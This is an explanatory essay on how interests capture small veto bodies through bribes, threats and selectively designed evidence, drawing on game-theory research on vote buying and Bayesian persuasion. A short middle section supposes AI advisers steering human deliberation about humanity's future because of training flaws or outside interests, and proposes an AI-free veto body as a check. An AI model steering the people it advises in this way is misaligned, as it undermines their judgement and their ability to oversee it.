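# Capture and targeting of deliberative bodies that hold a veto

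## Why would a small body with a veto attract outside influence?

Many public decisions must get past a small group that can block them but not write them. In Brazilian towns, for example, the mayor sends the council an itemised budget each year, and councillors may strike out particular programmes and public works. The mayor can then spend only on what remains. *Corruption and Legislature Size* (Britto and Fiorin, 2016) reports that, under the rule that applied from the 2004 election, towns with fewer than 47,619 inhabitants had nine councillors. A handful of votes can therefore decide whether a town gets a road, and a contractor who wants the road, or a landowner who doesn't, can easily find out who the councillors are.

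A veto body can block a proposal but cannot replace it with its own. The Brazilian councils don't fit this definition exactly, since councillors may also submit bills. A New York council in the 1780s fit it better. The governor sat with the state's chancellor and supreme court judges, or any two of them, and together they could return bills to the legislature with objections. In *The Federalist 73* (1788), Alexander Hamilton wrote that he thought the arrangement had worked well, but he worried that judges who met the governor so often might gradually adopt the governor's politics.

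An interest is any outside party that wants a particular decision, such as a firm, a state, a movement, or an AI system acting for one of them. A small body with a veto attracts interests because influencing a few members can achieve what would otherwise require influencing an electorate. The interest may also be another part of the same government. The US president's veto checks Congress, and Hamilton's first worry in the same essay was that Congress, if it could change the president's pay at will, would use cuts or raises to make the president give way. "A power over a man's support is a power over his will," he wrote, and he praised the constitutional clause that fixes the salary for the whole term.

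### Capture and the means to it

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say that capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. This is narrower than the common use of the word for almost any case in which a regulator pleases an industry. They allow that a labour union or another interest could take the industry's place, so the definition can extend to juries, councils and assemblies. A private faction then captures office-holders when it bends the decisions they make on the public's behalf to its own advantage.

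Intent matters because an industry may gain from a rule by coincidence, through a regulator's mistake, or because the rule serves everybody. Carpenter and Moss therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest that is open to rebuttal, and to show that policy moved away from it and that the industry's actions plausibly caused much of the shift. They concede that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are more common. In one of their examples, a telecommunications commissioner cast a pivotal vote in a run of industry-friendly decisions and left just over a year later for a vice-presidency at a company the agency regulated. Capture looks plausible there, but they insist that this is far from proof.

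They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if an interest has reduced the good a regulator does but the public is still better off with the regulator than without it, and strong if the public would be better off abolishing or replacing it. The same test suits a veto body, which may be worth keeping if it approves a favoured firm's projects without scrutiny but still stops other bad ones.

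Capture is a result that an interest can pursue by several means. Suppose a construction firm wants a bridge contract that a council of nine must approve. If the firm bribes or threatens a councillor, that is tampering, which means illegal influence on members through bribes, threats or forbidden contact. If the firm's director asks for a meeting and argues that the bridge will bring jobs, that is lobbying, which is lawful advocacy on an interest's behalf. If the firm arranges for the council to receive three engineers' reports in favour of the design but not a fourth, whose author doubts the foundations, that is selective briefing, which means steering a body by choosing which evidence, experts or arguments it receives, even if each item is true. If the firm uses any of these means to get the council to approve its overpriced bridges year after year, it has captured the council. A failed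 bribe is still tampering but does not amount to capture, and neither does successful lobbying for a bridge the town needs.

### Are the many harder to corrupt than the few?

The dispute about size goes back at least to Aristotle, who compared a multitude in his *Politics* to a large quantity of water, which spoils less easily than a little. He was mostly concerned there with the corruption of judgement. A single ruler may give way to anger, but a great many people are unlikely to all become angry and go wrong at the same moment. He discussed bribery in the *Constitution of the Athenians* (which some scholars credit to a pupil). There he approved of the Athenian people taking over the judicial powers of their Council, because small bodies are "more open to corruption, whether by actual money or influence". The small body in this case had five hundred members, chosen by lot.

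The comparison with water holds only if members go wrong independently. If one speaker or source of information reaches all of them at once, adding members does little to dilute that influence. Aristotle partly recognized this, since he assumed that most of the multitude were good and considered the objection that the many may split into parties.

In *The Federalist 10*, written in November 1787 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution, James Madison held that representatives must be numerous enough to guard against "the cabals of a few" and few enough to avoid "the confusion of a multitude". While arguing that a large republic is safer from an oppressive majority than a small one, he also observed that people who know their purpose is dishonourable distrust one another, and that the distrust grows with the number whose agreement they need. Madison did not apply this to the size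 of an assembly, but the same reasoning would make a plot harder to arrange among many members than among few. *The Federalist 55*, a later essay in the series published under the shared pen name Publius, held that sixty or seventy men deserve more trust with a given power than six or seven do, but that the reasoning reverses at six or seven thousand. Publius also pointed to the Congress that ran the revolutionary war, which was smaller than the planned House of Representatives with its initial sixty-five members. That Congress met in secret and handled all foreign dealings, yet by Publius's account nobody bought it. Publius was arguing for ratification, but the example does suggest that small size alone isn't enough for outsiders to capture a body.

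At first sight, modern evidence on local councils contradicts both Aristotle and Madison. For the 2004 election, Brazil's Superior Electoral Tribunal tied council size to population, starting at nine seats and adding one for every 47,619 inhabitants. Towns just above the first cut-off closely resembled towns just below it, except that they had a tenth councillor, so Britto and Fiorin could attribute differences between the two groups to the extra seat. Federal auditors, who picked towns by lottery, were more likely to find corruption in the towns with the tenth councillor. Britto and Fiorin suggest that an added councillor increases competition for a fixed budget, so councillors put more effort into winning projects for their own voters and less into watching the mayor, who also has to bargain with more of them to pass a budget.

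*More politicians, more corruption* (Bergh, Fink and Öhrvall, 2017) found a similar result in Sweden. It used the legal minimum sizes of Swedish councils in much the same way, together with an anonymous 2008 survey of 1,184 leading local politicians and civil servants. Respondents in municipalities with more council seats reported more corruption problems. Surprisingly for a country with Sweden's reputation, about 60 percent of respondents indicated that someone had offered officials in their municipality money or other benefits, and 23 percent reported threats against themselves.

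I would not carry these findings straight over to a veto body.

The Brazilian study compares councils of nine and ten seats, and the average Swedish council has more than forty, so neither study shows how a group of nine would compare with a group of nine hundred. Both measure corruption in the whole municipality, much of which may occur in the administration. Part of the Brazilian mechanism also depends on councillors winning projects for their voters, which members of a body with only a veto cannot do directly. The other part still applies, because anyone who needs the consent of more members has more members to bargain with. This may or may not make the whole bargain more expensive since, as Bergh and colleagues note, each vote costs less in a larger legislature but a buyer needs more of them.

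### How many members an interest needs

How many members an interest must win over depends on both the body's size and its voting threshold, the number of votes needed to pass or block a proposal. Suppose a body has nine members and five votes make a veto. If five vote to veto and four do not, each of the five is a pivotal member, meaning one whose single vote changes the outcome, given how the others vote. Any of them could let the proposal pass by switching. If six vote to veto and three do not, no member is pivotal, and an interest gains nothing by winning over just one.

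A veto is one-sided, and so the two camps around it face different tasks. An interest that wants things left alone must trigger the veto. An interest that wants change must prevent it. In a body of *n* members where *k* votes make a veto, the opponent of a proposal needs *k* members, while its supporter must hold back *n* − *k* + 1. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so any rule that makes one task harder makes the other easier by the same amount. For nine members the counts are these:

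| Votes that make a veto | Members needed to trigger it | Members needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

The table assumes that an interest starts with no members on its side. In practice, members already have leanings, which can greatly reduce the number it must win over. If the threshold is five and three members already lean toward a veto, the opponent needs only two more, while the supporter must keep any five of the other six from voting for one.

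Even when each side needs five members, their tasks differ. Where members must vote to veto a proposal, a member who is absent or undecided helps it pass. Where members must vote to approve it, absence protects the status quo. Hamilton thought a president would more often fail to use the veto when it was needed than use it too much, and he observed that a British king would rather use his influence to stop a bill before it reached him than refuse it openly. If supporters can bring back a blocked proposal, opponents have to win every time and supporters only once, which gives supporters a serious advantage when the decision cannot be undone.

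A captured veto body cannot enact anything, which limits the damage it can do, but it can let bad proposals through and block good ones. Hamilton argued that preventing a number of bad laws was worth losing a few good ones, because he thought constant change in the laws was the great defect of American government. Someone who believes delay is the larger danger has no reason to accept that argument.

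### A veto for people who work without AI

The trade becomes much starker when the decision concerns humanity's long-term future. *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage in which the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a time when humanity has secured itself against existential catastrophe and can consider at leisure which future it wants. Ord calls this the Long Reflection. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* cites two rough estimates of its length, perhaps a million years from the philosopher William MacAskill and thousands or millions of years from the writer Wei Dai.

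People engaged in such a project would probably consult AI advisers, which might steer them because of a flaw in training or because some interest had shaped the advisers. Institutions are poorly placed to notice this. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-augmented deliberation. An unassisted body, which deliberates and votes without using AI systems, is appealing because it could block what the advised majority concludes. Its members need not be wiser than the advisers. Hamilton made the same point about the president's veto, which he justified by the fallibility of the body it checks and the low odds that one error will affect every part of a government at once. An unassisted body would be useful to the extent that its mistakes had different causes from those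 of the AI-advised. That difference might be small if its members had spent their lives reading what AI systems wrote.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for giving AI systems most high-stakes decisions once there is strong evidence that they are aligned and they have proved themselves on smaller matters, since they could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. One of its arguments counts against any human veto, because people might not believe AI systems that reached a correct but surprising moral answer. The essay illustrates the stakes with population ethics. Totalism holds that the value of a population is its total welfare, while critical-level theories hold that an extra life adds value only if its welfare passes a certain level. The best world on a critical-level theory might achieve around 1 percent of the value possible on totalism,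 and the best totalist world might be bad on a critical-level theory.

That example also shows the risk of a veto, though. If so much depends on one abstract question, a civilisation would lose nearly everything whether its advisers nudged it toward the false answer or the body with the veto rejected the true one. A mistaken veto does little harm if there are a million years to decide, because the advisers can come back with better arguments. But Bentham's Bulldog expects many of the decisions to come fast, in a period of very rapid technological change, when a mistaken veto could be as final as a mistaken approval.

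A brief search found no published proposal that specifies such a body. The nearest is Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, which sets out a method for ethical deliberation with AI help. Rivelli confines AI to the stage where people explore possibilities, known as the context of discovery, and holds that questions of value require human judgement and accountability. That method divides tasks between people and AI, whereas a veto for an unassisted body would divide people into separate groups. Its designers would have to decide the number of members, how many must agree to a veto, and whether a blocked conclusion may return. If each of nine members had a veto, an interest that had steered the advisers would still have to keep all nine from using it. If a veto required all nine to agree, the interest would need to stop only one.

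## What does it cost to bribe or threaten a voting body?

The number of members an interest must win over does not by itself determine how much it must pay them. Economists who model bribery as a game have found that under some voting rules, five members cost about five times as much as one, as one would expect. Under other rules, a committee will accept less in total than any of its members would ask alone.

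### Five votes for almost nothing

In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2004) imagines three neighbours who jointly own a green area. A developer who plans to crowd the land with houses offers a very low price for it. The sale needs two of their votes and would leave each neighbour worse off by, say, 1 unit of money. Before the vote, the developer promises each neighbour 0.01 for a yes vote, plus 1 more if that vote turns out to be pivotal. The same argument works for five neighbours when the sale needs three votes.

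A neighbour doesn't know how the other four will vote, so he has to consider every case.

| Yes votes among the other four | His result if he votes yes | His result if he votes no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | The sale fails, he gains 0.01 | The sale fails, 0 |
| 2 | The sale passes, he loses 1 and receives 1.01 | The sale fails, 0 |
| 3 or 4 | The sale passes, he loses 1 and receives 0.01 | The sale passes, he loses 1 |

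In every row he is 0.01 better off voting yes. All five therefore vote yes, and nobody is pivotal, because any one of them could switch without changing the result. The developer owes 0.05 in total, while the neighbours lose 5 between them. A single owner would have held out for slightly more than 1.

The trick works because one neighbour's vote usually can't save the green area, so he will sell his vote for very little even though he would want 1 for giving up the area itself. Agreeing beforehand to vote no doesn't help, because each neighbour still gains 0.01 by breaking his word, whatever the others do. A binding contract among them would help, and Dal Bó suggests that political parties partly serve this purpose for legislators. The sale would go through even if it were worth only 0.10 to the developer, although it costs the neighbours 5. She could also make the offer to only four of them,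 since the vote would then be four to one, with still no pivotal member.

The trick fails if all five must agree. Any neighbour can then stop the sale, so if it goes through, every yes vote was pivotal and the developer owes each neighbour 1.01. The total is 5.05, about what the naive guess predicted. Dal Bó's result holds for every rule short of unanimity. When any single member can block a proposal, supporters of a harmful one can't get it through for almost nothing, but opponents of a good one can still block it that way. They make all five members the same kind of promise in return for a vote to block. Everyone then blocks, so again nobody is pivotal and the opponents owe almost nothing.

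The trick also fails under a secret ballot. The developer can't tell who voted yes or whose vote was pivotal, so she can only promise money on condition that the sale goes through. Her cheapest plan is to promise three neighbours slightly more than 1 each, about 3 in total, so that they would welcome the sale. More generally, buying a committee with an odd number of members *N* costs (*N* + 1)/2 times one member's loss. Dal Bó finds the same price when the buyer can see the votes but can only offer a fixed sum for a yes. Without the clause about pivotal votes, then, five members cost three times as much as one.

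Members may also dislike voting the wrong way whatever the outcome, because of conscience or because their constituents are watching. In Dal Bó's three-member case, if a yes vote in itself costs a member *c*, the buyer pays the smaller of 3*c* and 2(1 + *c*). For *c* = 0.1 that is 0.3, and for *c* = 3 it is 8. So a mild dislike of voting yes raises the price only a little above zero.

Dal Bó also looks at a committee that can change its own rules. If members hear the offers and then vote secretly on whether to require unanimity for the main decision, nobody can capture the committee for free. But if switching to unanimity needs everyone's consent, the buyer can stop the switch by compensating one member. If any single member can force the switch, the buyer must compensate all of them, but then any member can also block whatever they dislike. He sees a milder version of this in the US Congress,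 where legislators can send a bill through an extra committee and so raise the majority it effectively needs.

The scheme depends on members believing that the buyer would pay. If exactly three neighbours voted yes, she would owe 3.03, and no court would make her pay a bribe. Dal Bó answers that a large company dealing with one legislature after another has a reputation to protect. But when the scheme works, she never has to make the large payment, so members have few chances to see whether she would. In *Bribing Voters*, a longer version of the work, Dal Bó (2000) finds that limits on her credibility can weaken her influence, though she may also save money if members think she is richer or more eager than she is.

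Software can supply some of the missing trust. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a similar scheme, credited to Andrew Miller. In an online vote that pays a prize to everyone who sides with the majority, an attacker promises to pay the prize and a little extra to anyone who votes his way and ends up in the minority. Voting his way is then the better choice whatever the others do, so he wins and pays nothing. Buterin notes that the attacker could make the promise credible with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically when its conditions are met.

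*Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) reports that smart contracts already buy and verify votes, through active marketplaces such as Votium, in decentralised autonomous organisations, which are online bodies whose members vote with digital tokens. This evidence applies to bodies that vote in public on a blockchain. A program can check much less about votes in a jury or council, and the same paper describes mass bribery under secret ballots as generally considered unrealistic.

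### Why buying everyone can cost less than buying enough

Dal Bó lets the buyer make a very flexible promise. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) lets her pay a member only for his own vote, whatever the others do. She also doesn't know how much each member dislikes the proposal, and she wants it to pass for certain even if the members settle on the pattern of voting that is worst for her.

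Suppose a body has three members and needs two votes to pass a proposal. Each member would lose between 0 and 1 if it passed, with every value equally likely, and only he knows his own loss. If the buyer approaches two members, the third votes no, so she needs both of the others. Each of their votes then decides the outcome whenever the other accepts. A member whose loss is close to 1 will refuse any smaller offer, and the buyer can't tell whose loss is that high, so she must offer 1 to each, or 2 in total, to be sure of both votes.

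Suppose she offers the same bribe to all three. Each member accepts if the bribe exceeds his loss multiplied by the chance that his vote is pivotal. Say each accepts when his loss is below some cutoff *c*. Losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each member accepts with probability *c*. A member's vote is pivotal if exactly one of the other two accepts, which has probability 2*c*(1 − *c*). A member whose loss is exactly *c* therefore expects to lose 2*c*²(1 − *c*) by accepting.

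The members can hold to a cutoff only if the bribe equals that amount, which is highest when *c* is 2/3, at 8/27, or about 0.30. If the buyer offers slightly more, a member at any cutoff would rather accept, so no cutoff holds and all three vote yes. Three bribes of 8/27 come to 8/9, which is less than half the cost of buying two members. The proposal needs only two votes to pass, but the third makes each of the others less likely to decide the outcome.

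Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that, for a wide class of distributions of loss, the buyer should approach at least about 50 percent more members than the threshold requires, or everyone if the body is too small. The more the members' losses vary, the more members she should approach. If the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she pays everyone, and her total cost equals the threshold times the highest possible chance that exactly that many members accept. This formula gives the costs below for bodies in which two-thirds must agree, shown beside the cost when all must agree.

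| Members | Votes needed | Cost when two-thirds must agree | Cost when all must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.89 | 3 |
| 30 | 20 | 3.1 | 30 |
| 300 | 200 | 9.8 | 300 |

Under the two-thirds rule, a body a hundred times as large costs only about eleven times as much to bribe. In general, multiplying the size and the threshold by the same number raises the cost by a smaller factor. Under unanimity, however, the cost rises in proportion to size, because each member knows that his refusal would stop the proposal, so the buyer can't persuade him that his vote hardly matters.

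The 2019 draft of *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff) compares its theory with the case of Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader who went to prison for jury tampering. According to a former associate who testified against him, Hoffa tried to reach as many jurors as he could, offered little (in one case help with a promotion) and made surprisingly little effort to hide it. The theory predicts this behavior from a buyer who wants each juror to think the others have already given in.

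Bribes cost more when they are secret. If members learn only of their own bribes, each must suspect that the buyer has approached just as many people as she needs, which would make his vote pivotal. Louis-Sidois and Musolff show that she must then pay the full 1 to as many members as the threshold requires, which brings the price in the three-member case back to 2. Since bribes are illegal and usually private, this higher figure is probably the better guide for most real bodies. Dal Bó's buyer doesn't face this problem, because her promise covers every case and a member doesn't need to know what the others heard.

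### How many members make a body safe?

Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016), in *A Capture Theory of Committees*, turn the question around and ask how large a body must be before an interest gives up on bribery. An official who wants projects judged on their merits appoints *n* experts, and a project needs the approval of all of them, so each can block it. The model uses these quantities:

- *s* is the project's value to the public. It may lie anywhere between −*S* and *S*, with every value equally likely. The experts can see it, but the interest can't.
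- *v* is what the interest gains if the experts approve.
- α is an expert's corruptibility, meaning how much weight she gives to a unit of bribe compared with a unit of public value. An expert with α = 0 has no price.
- μ is the average of α in the pool from which the official chooses.

The interest promises each expert a bribe *b*, which it pays only on approval. An expert approves if *s* + α*b* is above zero, so a bribe leads her to accept some projects that harm the public. Everyone must approve, so the outcome depends on the least corruptible expert, whose expected corruptibility is μₙ.

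Without bribes, a project passes half the time. If the interest puts a small total *B* on the table, each expert has an offer of *B*/*n*, and the chance of approval rises by μₙ*B*/(2*nS*). The interest values that rise at *v* times as much. It expects to pay about half of *B*, because it pays only when the project passes. Even the first unit of bribery is therefore a bad investment if μₙ*v*/(2*nS*) is no more than 1/2, which simplifies to

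μₙ / *n* ≤ *S* / *v*.

If all experts are equally corruptible, μₙ equals μ, and the smallest safe body has μ*v*/*S* members, rounded up. If corruptibility instead follows an exponential distribution, in which many people have little and a few have a lot, the expected minimum among *n* people is μ/*n*. The condition becomes μ/*n*² ≤ *S*/*v*, and the smallest safe body has √(μ*v*/*S*) members.

Suppose μ*v*/*S* is 20, as it would be if μ were 1 and the interest stood to gain 20 times the most that the public could lose. A body of equally corruptible experts then needs 20 members, whereas one with the exponential spread needs only 5, since the square root of 20 is about 4.5. An extra member adds to the total bribe in either body, but in the varied body the extra member may also be someone very hard to buy, who could stop the project alone. This suggests that people who choose a veto body should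 care about variety in integrity as well as its average level, though nobody can measure α before appointing someone.

The figure of 5 depends on every expert knowing the project's true value. Name-Correa and Yildirim also consider experts who must pay to find it out. Under unanimity, one expert finds out the value and the rest approve, leaving the decision to her. The interest doesn't know which one she is, so it would still have to bribe all of them, but only her corruptibility matters. The safe size goes back up to μ*v*/*S*, or 20, even with the exponential spread. The uninformed members only make the bribe more expensive. Requiring experts to defend their decisions lowers the safe size. If each expert must later justify approving a harmful project, at a personal cost equal to the harm, the safe size in the uniform case falls from 20 to 10.

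### Why threats are cheaper than bribes

A bribe has to be paid when it works, but a threat has to be carried out only when it fails, so an interest whose threat is perfectly effective spends nothing on carrying it out. In the earlier example of five neighbours under unanimity, the developer had to pay 5.05 in bribes. Suppose she instead makes each neighbour believe that he will suffer a harm slightly worse than 1 if the sale fails. All five then prefer the sale and vote for it, and she harms nobody. Unanimity made bribery expensive, but it does not protect the neighbours from a threat they all believe.

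The interest's threats are limited by how much harm it can credibly promise. Name-Correa and Yildirim give the interest a total capacity for threats, *T̄*, which it must divide among the members. They assume a member weighs a unit of threatened harm the same as a unit of bribe, so the two methods differ only in what they cost the interest. The condition for a safe body becomes μₙ/*n* ≤ *S*/(*v* + *T̄*). If the interest in the example with *v* = 20 also has a threat capacity of 20, the safe size rises from 20 to 40 for equally corruptible members, and from 5 to 7 for the exponential spread. The interest will either use its whole capacity or make no threats, because the more a threat raises the chance of approval, the less likely the interest is to have to carry it out.

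In this model, a larger body dilutes threats because the interest has to spread a fixed capacity over more people. This assumption fits harms inflicted on one member at a time. It fits poorly when a single act, such as publishing all the members' names, would hurt everyone, because an extra member may then add no protection.

Threats can also sway officials who would refuse a bribe. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models politicians who want re-election and would choose good policies if left alone. Threats from an interest group can make even honest ones adopt bad policies. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) considers groups that can use both bribes (*plata*, silver) and threats (*plomo*, lead). The prospect of punishment lowers the value of public office, so able people are less inclined to seek it. The theory predicts more corruption and less able officials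 when threats are cheaper. For a veto body, this means suitable people may decline to serve even in years when nobody is threatened.

### When the interest wants the veto

The safe sizes of 20 and 5 apply when an interest wants approval and needs every member's consent. If it instead wants to stop a proposal that any one member can block, it needs only one corrupt member, and each extra seat gives it another chance of finding one.

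If 2 percent of the people in the pool would sell a veto at a price the interest is willing to pay, and officials fill the seats at random, the chance that a body of *n* has at least one such member is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. The last column shows the chance of at least two, for bodies where a veto takes two votes.

| Members | Chance of at least one buyable member | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
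| 5 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 22% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% |

The 2 percent is only an assumption, and the true share surely depends on the stakes. Name-Correa and Yildirim mention a member of the International Olympic Committee who reportedly claimed that at least 5 to 7 percent of its members had taken or solicited bribes from cities bidding for the Games. If 5 percent of people could be bought, the chance of at least one buyable member would be 46 percent in a body of 12 and over 99 percent in a body of 100. But the 5 to 7 percent figure is one person's estimate for an unusual body that rich bidders had courted for years, so it is a poor guide to the share among ordinary citizens.

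These figures probably overstate the danger, because the interest must also find a member who can be bought. In a body of 100 with two buyable members, an interest that asked people at random would on average approach about 33 honest members first, and any of them might report it. The figures overstate the danger less if the interest has good information about members' debts or ambitions, and not at all if a member already shares its view and so needs no bribe.

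When any member can block a decision, adding members protects a body against interests that want approval but exposes it to those that want a veto. The body of 20, which was just large enough to make approval too expensive to buy, has a one-in-three chance of including someone who would sell a veto. The body of five has a one-in-ten chance, but it deters someone trying to buy approval only if its members differ enough in integrity.

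A higher threshold for a veto makes corrupt vetoes less likely but corrupt approvals easier. If a quarter of the members must object, the chance that enough of them can be bought to force a veto is about 0.15 percent for 12 members and practically zero for 100. But no member can then stop a proposal alone, and an interest that wants approval can again tell each of them that his vote won't matter. The choice of threshold should therefore depend on which mistake is worse. If a wrong approval would be final and a wrong veto would only cause delay, a low threshold is better, even if it allows some corrupt vetoes.

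### What changes when two interests compete

If a rival is also bidding, the buyer must pay enough to stop the rival from buying the votes back. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder 1996) shows that a buyer who expects a rival to move last will often do best to buy more members than she needs. Suppose that five members have no opinion of their own, three votes decide, and the rival would pay up to 6 to win. If the buyer secures exactly three members, the rival has to turn only one of them, so the buyer must pay each of the three 6, or 18 in total. If she secures four, the rival must turn two, so she can pay 3 each, or 12 in total. If she secures all five, the rival must turn three, so she can pay 2 each, or 10 in total.

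Buying everyone is again cheapest, but for a different reason than in the single-buyer model, and the price is no longer small. It exceeds everything the rival would have spent. If every member can block, the buyer who wants approval is much worse off. Her rival needs to turn only one of the five members, so she must pay each of them 6, or 30 in total. A one-member veto therefore strongly favours the side that wants to block whenever both sides are willing to pay.

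Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, tested this with people playing two lobbies that bid for the votes of seven legislators, whose behaviour the experimenters had fixed in advance. The lobbies did buy oversized majorities, and they mostly responded as predicted to changes in the stakes or the legislators' leanings. But the theory predicted the exact number and size of the bribes rather poorly, and did even worse when both lobbies bid at the same time. Since no person played a legislator, the experiment tests how buyers bid, not how members respond.

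Who wins, and at what cost, also depends on whether the parties buy votes outright or promise money that is due only if they win. *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) lets two parties take turns raising their offers. In one example, three voters would gain 3.1, 2.1 and −5.1 if party X won instead of party Y. X would pay at most 2.2 to win and Y at most 4.2, and bids must be in whole units. If the parties can only promise money, they compete for the second voter, who leans toward X. Y promises 3, X answers with 1, Y raises its offer to 4, and X raises its offer to 2. Y then gives up because it would need to promise at least 5, so X wins and pays the second voter 2. If the parties can instead buy votes outright, X knows that Y will outbid it and that any money it spent would be lost. X therefore stays out, and Y wins with a bid of 1 per vote. More generally, when votes are bought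 outright, the side that values winning more wins at almost no cost, whatever the voters prefer.

This result may not hold for a small body, because Dekel and colleagues assume that voters ignore the chance of casting the deciding vote. They defend that assumption for large elections, but in a council of nine the chance is often substantial. Competition among bribers can also make bribery harder to deter. In Name-Correa and Yildirim's model, several applicants compete for one approval, and the official needs a larger committee to deter bribery when there are more applicants.

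### Where real bodies depart from the models

Dal Bó cites American data in which the benefits that interest groups obtained from politics were worth around 10,000 times what the groups spent. Being able to capture committees for almost no money would explain this old puzzle, but the same ratio would appear if the money bought very little and the groups would have received most of the benefits anyway. The data also cover elected politicians rather than juries or appointed bodies.

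The cheapest schemes need a buyer who can see individual votes, quickly explain a complicated offer to people who may be hostile, and persuade them that she will pay. They also need members who have no objection to taking money, but real members may fear prison, think bribery shameful, or go to the police. If each of the five neighbours put the risk of taking an illegal payment at 0.5, the developer would have to buy at least four of them at 0.5 each, even with her clause about pivotal votes. She would spend about 2 instead of 0.05. Even a moderate fear of punishment therefore raises the price more than a few extra members do.

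Requiring two people to act together doesn't reliably reduce bribery. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, tested this requirement on the briber's side in a laboratory game. It had no effect when the game was played once but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

Real members also talk before they vote. Louis-Sidois and Musolff leave out information sharing, and Dal Bó's members can make agreements but not enforce them. In a jury that sits together for weeks, members may come to care what the others think of them, so breaking a promise to vote no could be far from a trivial loss. Talk could also help the buyer if it spreads the belief that most members have already given in. Name-Correa and Yildirim's basic model goes furthest in setting information aside, since every expert sees the project's true value and bribes can change only her vote. An interest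 group that controls what members learn could get the decision it wants without corrupting them.

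## Can a body be misled with true information?

A company that wants a project approved usually pays for the studies of it. Even if it publishes every result, it has chosen what to study and how. That choice alone can win over members of the body who take no money and know exactly what the company wants. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after Bayes's rule for revising a probability based on evidence.

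### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full outcome, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

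The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 defendants in every 100 if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a test that incriminates all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the test incriminates the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are not. An incriminating result therefore means a 50 percent chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60 even though she knows that only 30 are guilty.

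The judge is right about the odds, but she can't order a better test. She decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, the same as if she had acquitted everyone, so the investigation is worth nothing to her. The prosecutor has no reason to let the test miss anyone guilty, since that would lose him a conviction and make the other incriminating results less convincing. He also has the test incriminate as many innocent people as possible without making the judge acquit the whole incriminated group.

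A stricter judge forces him to add fewer. If she convicts only at 75 percent, then 30 guilty defendants can carry at most 10 innocent ones with them. Convictions fall from 60 to 40, and wrongful ones from 30 to 10. The same arithmetic applies to a council that considers 100 projects, of which 30 are good, when one company designs all the studies:

| Certainty the council requires | Projects approved | Bad projects approved |
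|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 60% | 50 | 20 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 |

A stricter standard causes no wrong vetoes here, because the company wants every good project approved and makes sure the studies favour them all. It can cause more of them when the interest wants a veto. Suppose 90 projects in 100 are good, and the studies are designed by someone who opposes all 100. If the council approves at 50 percent, the opponent's best study flags the 10 bad projects and 10 good ones, and the council vetoes 20. If the council requires 75 percent, the study can flag 30 good projects along with the 10 bad, and the council vetoes all 40. The same change that cut wrong approvals from 30 to 10 in the company's case therefore raises wrong vetoes from 10 to 30 in this one.

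All of these figures depend on the interest being unable to falsify or hide a result, which Kamenica and Gentzkow call a key assumption of their model. The assumption is a better fit for a company that must register and publish its trials than for one that quietly drops the studies it dislikes.

### Which member does the interest have to convince?

Suppose three council members all want good projects and no bad ones, but one votes yes when at least 50 percent sure that a project is good, another at 60 percent and the third at 75 percent. They all read the same published study, and 30 projects in 100 are good. If one yes vote is enough to pass a project, the company designs its study to persuade the most lenient member and wins approval for 60 projects in 100. If it needs two votes, it must persuade the member at 60 percent, and it wins 50. If it needs all three, it must persuade the strictest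 member, and it wins 40.

Unanimity thus gives the strictest member control over how much the company must reveal. Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, prove that when members' interests coincide, the persuader does as well as if it faced the strictest member alone. The more lenient members benefit from the strictest member's presence. They also prove that under unanimity an extra member never helps the persuader, provided members can absorb the evidence without effort.

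Members often want different things, and majority rule can then serve them badly. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that a politician who designs a public study can aim its possible results at different winning coalitions and leave a majority of voters strictly worse off. In a made-up example, a council of three districts votes on a project that will benefit exactly one of them, but nobody knows which. That district gains 1.1 and each of the others loses 1. Each member has a one-in-three chance of gaining, so all would vote no.

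The politician now commissions a study that always names one district that will not benefit. The members for the other two districts each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so they vote yes, and the project always passes by two votes to one. Over many such projects, each district loses an average of 0.3 per project, although every yes vote was sensible when cast. If the project needed all three votes, no honest study could get it through, because three districts can't all have an even chance of being the one that gains. Alonso and Câmara find conditions under which a majority of voters would prefer a supermajority or unanimity rule.

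### What private briefings add

So far every member has seen the same evidence. Under any rule short of unanimity, an interest can do much better by briefing members separately. Bardhi and Guo show that it can win approval with near certainty if it is allowed to base each member's briefing on everything it knows about the project.

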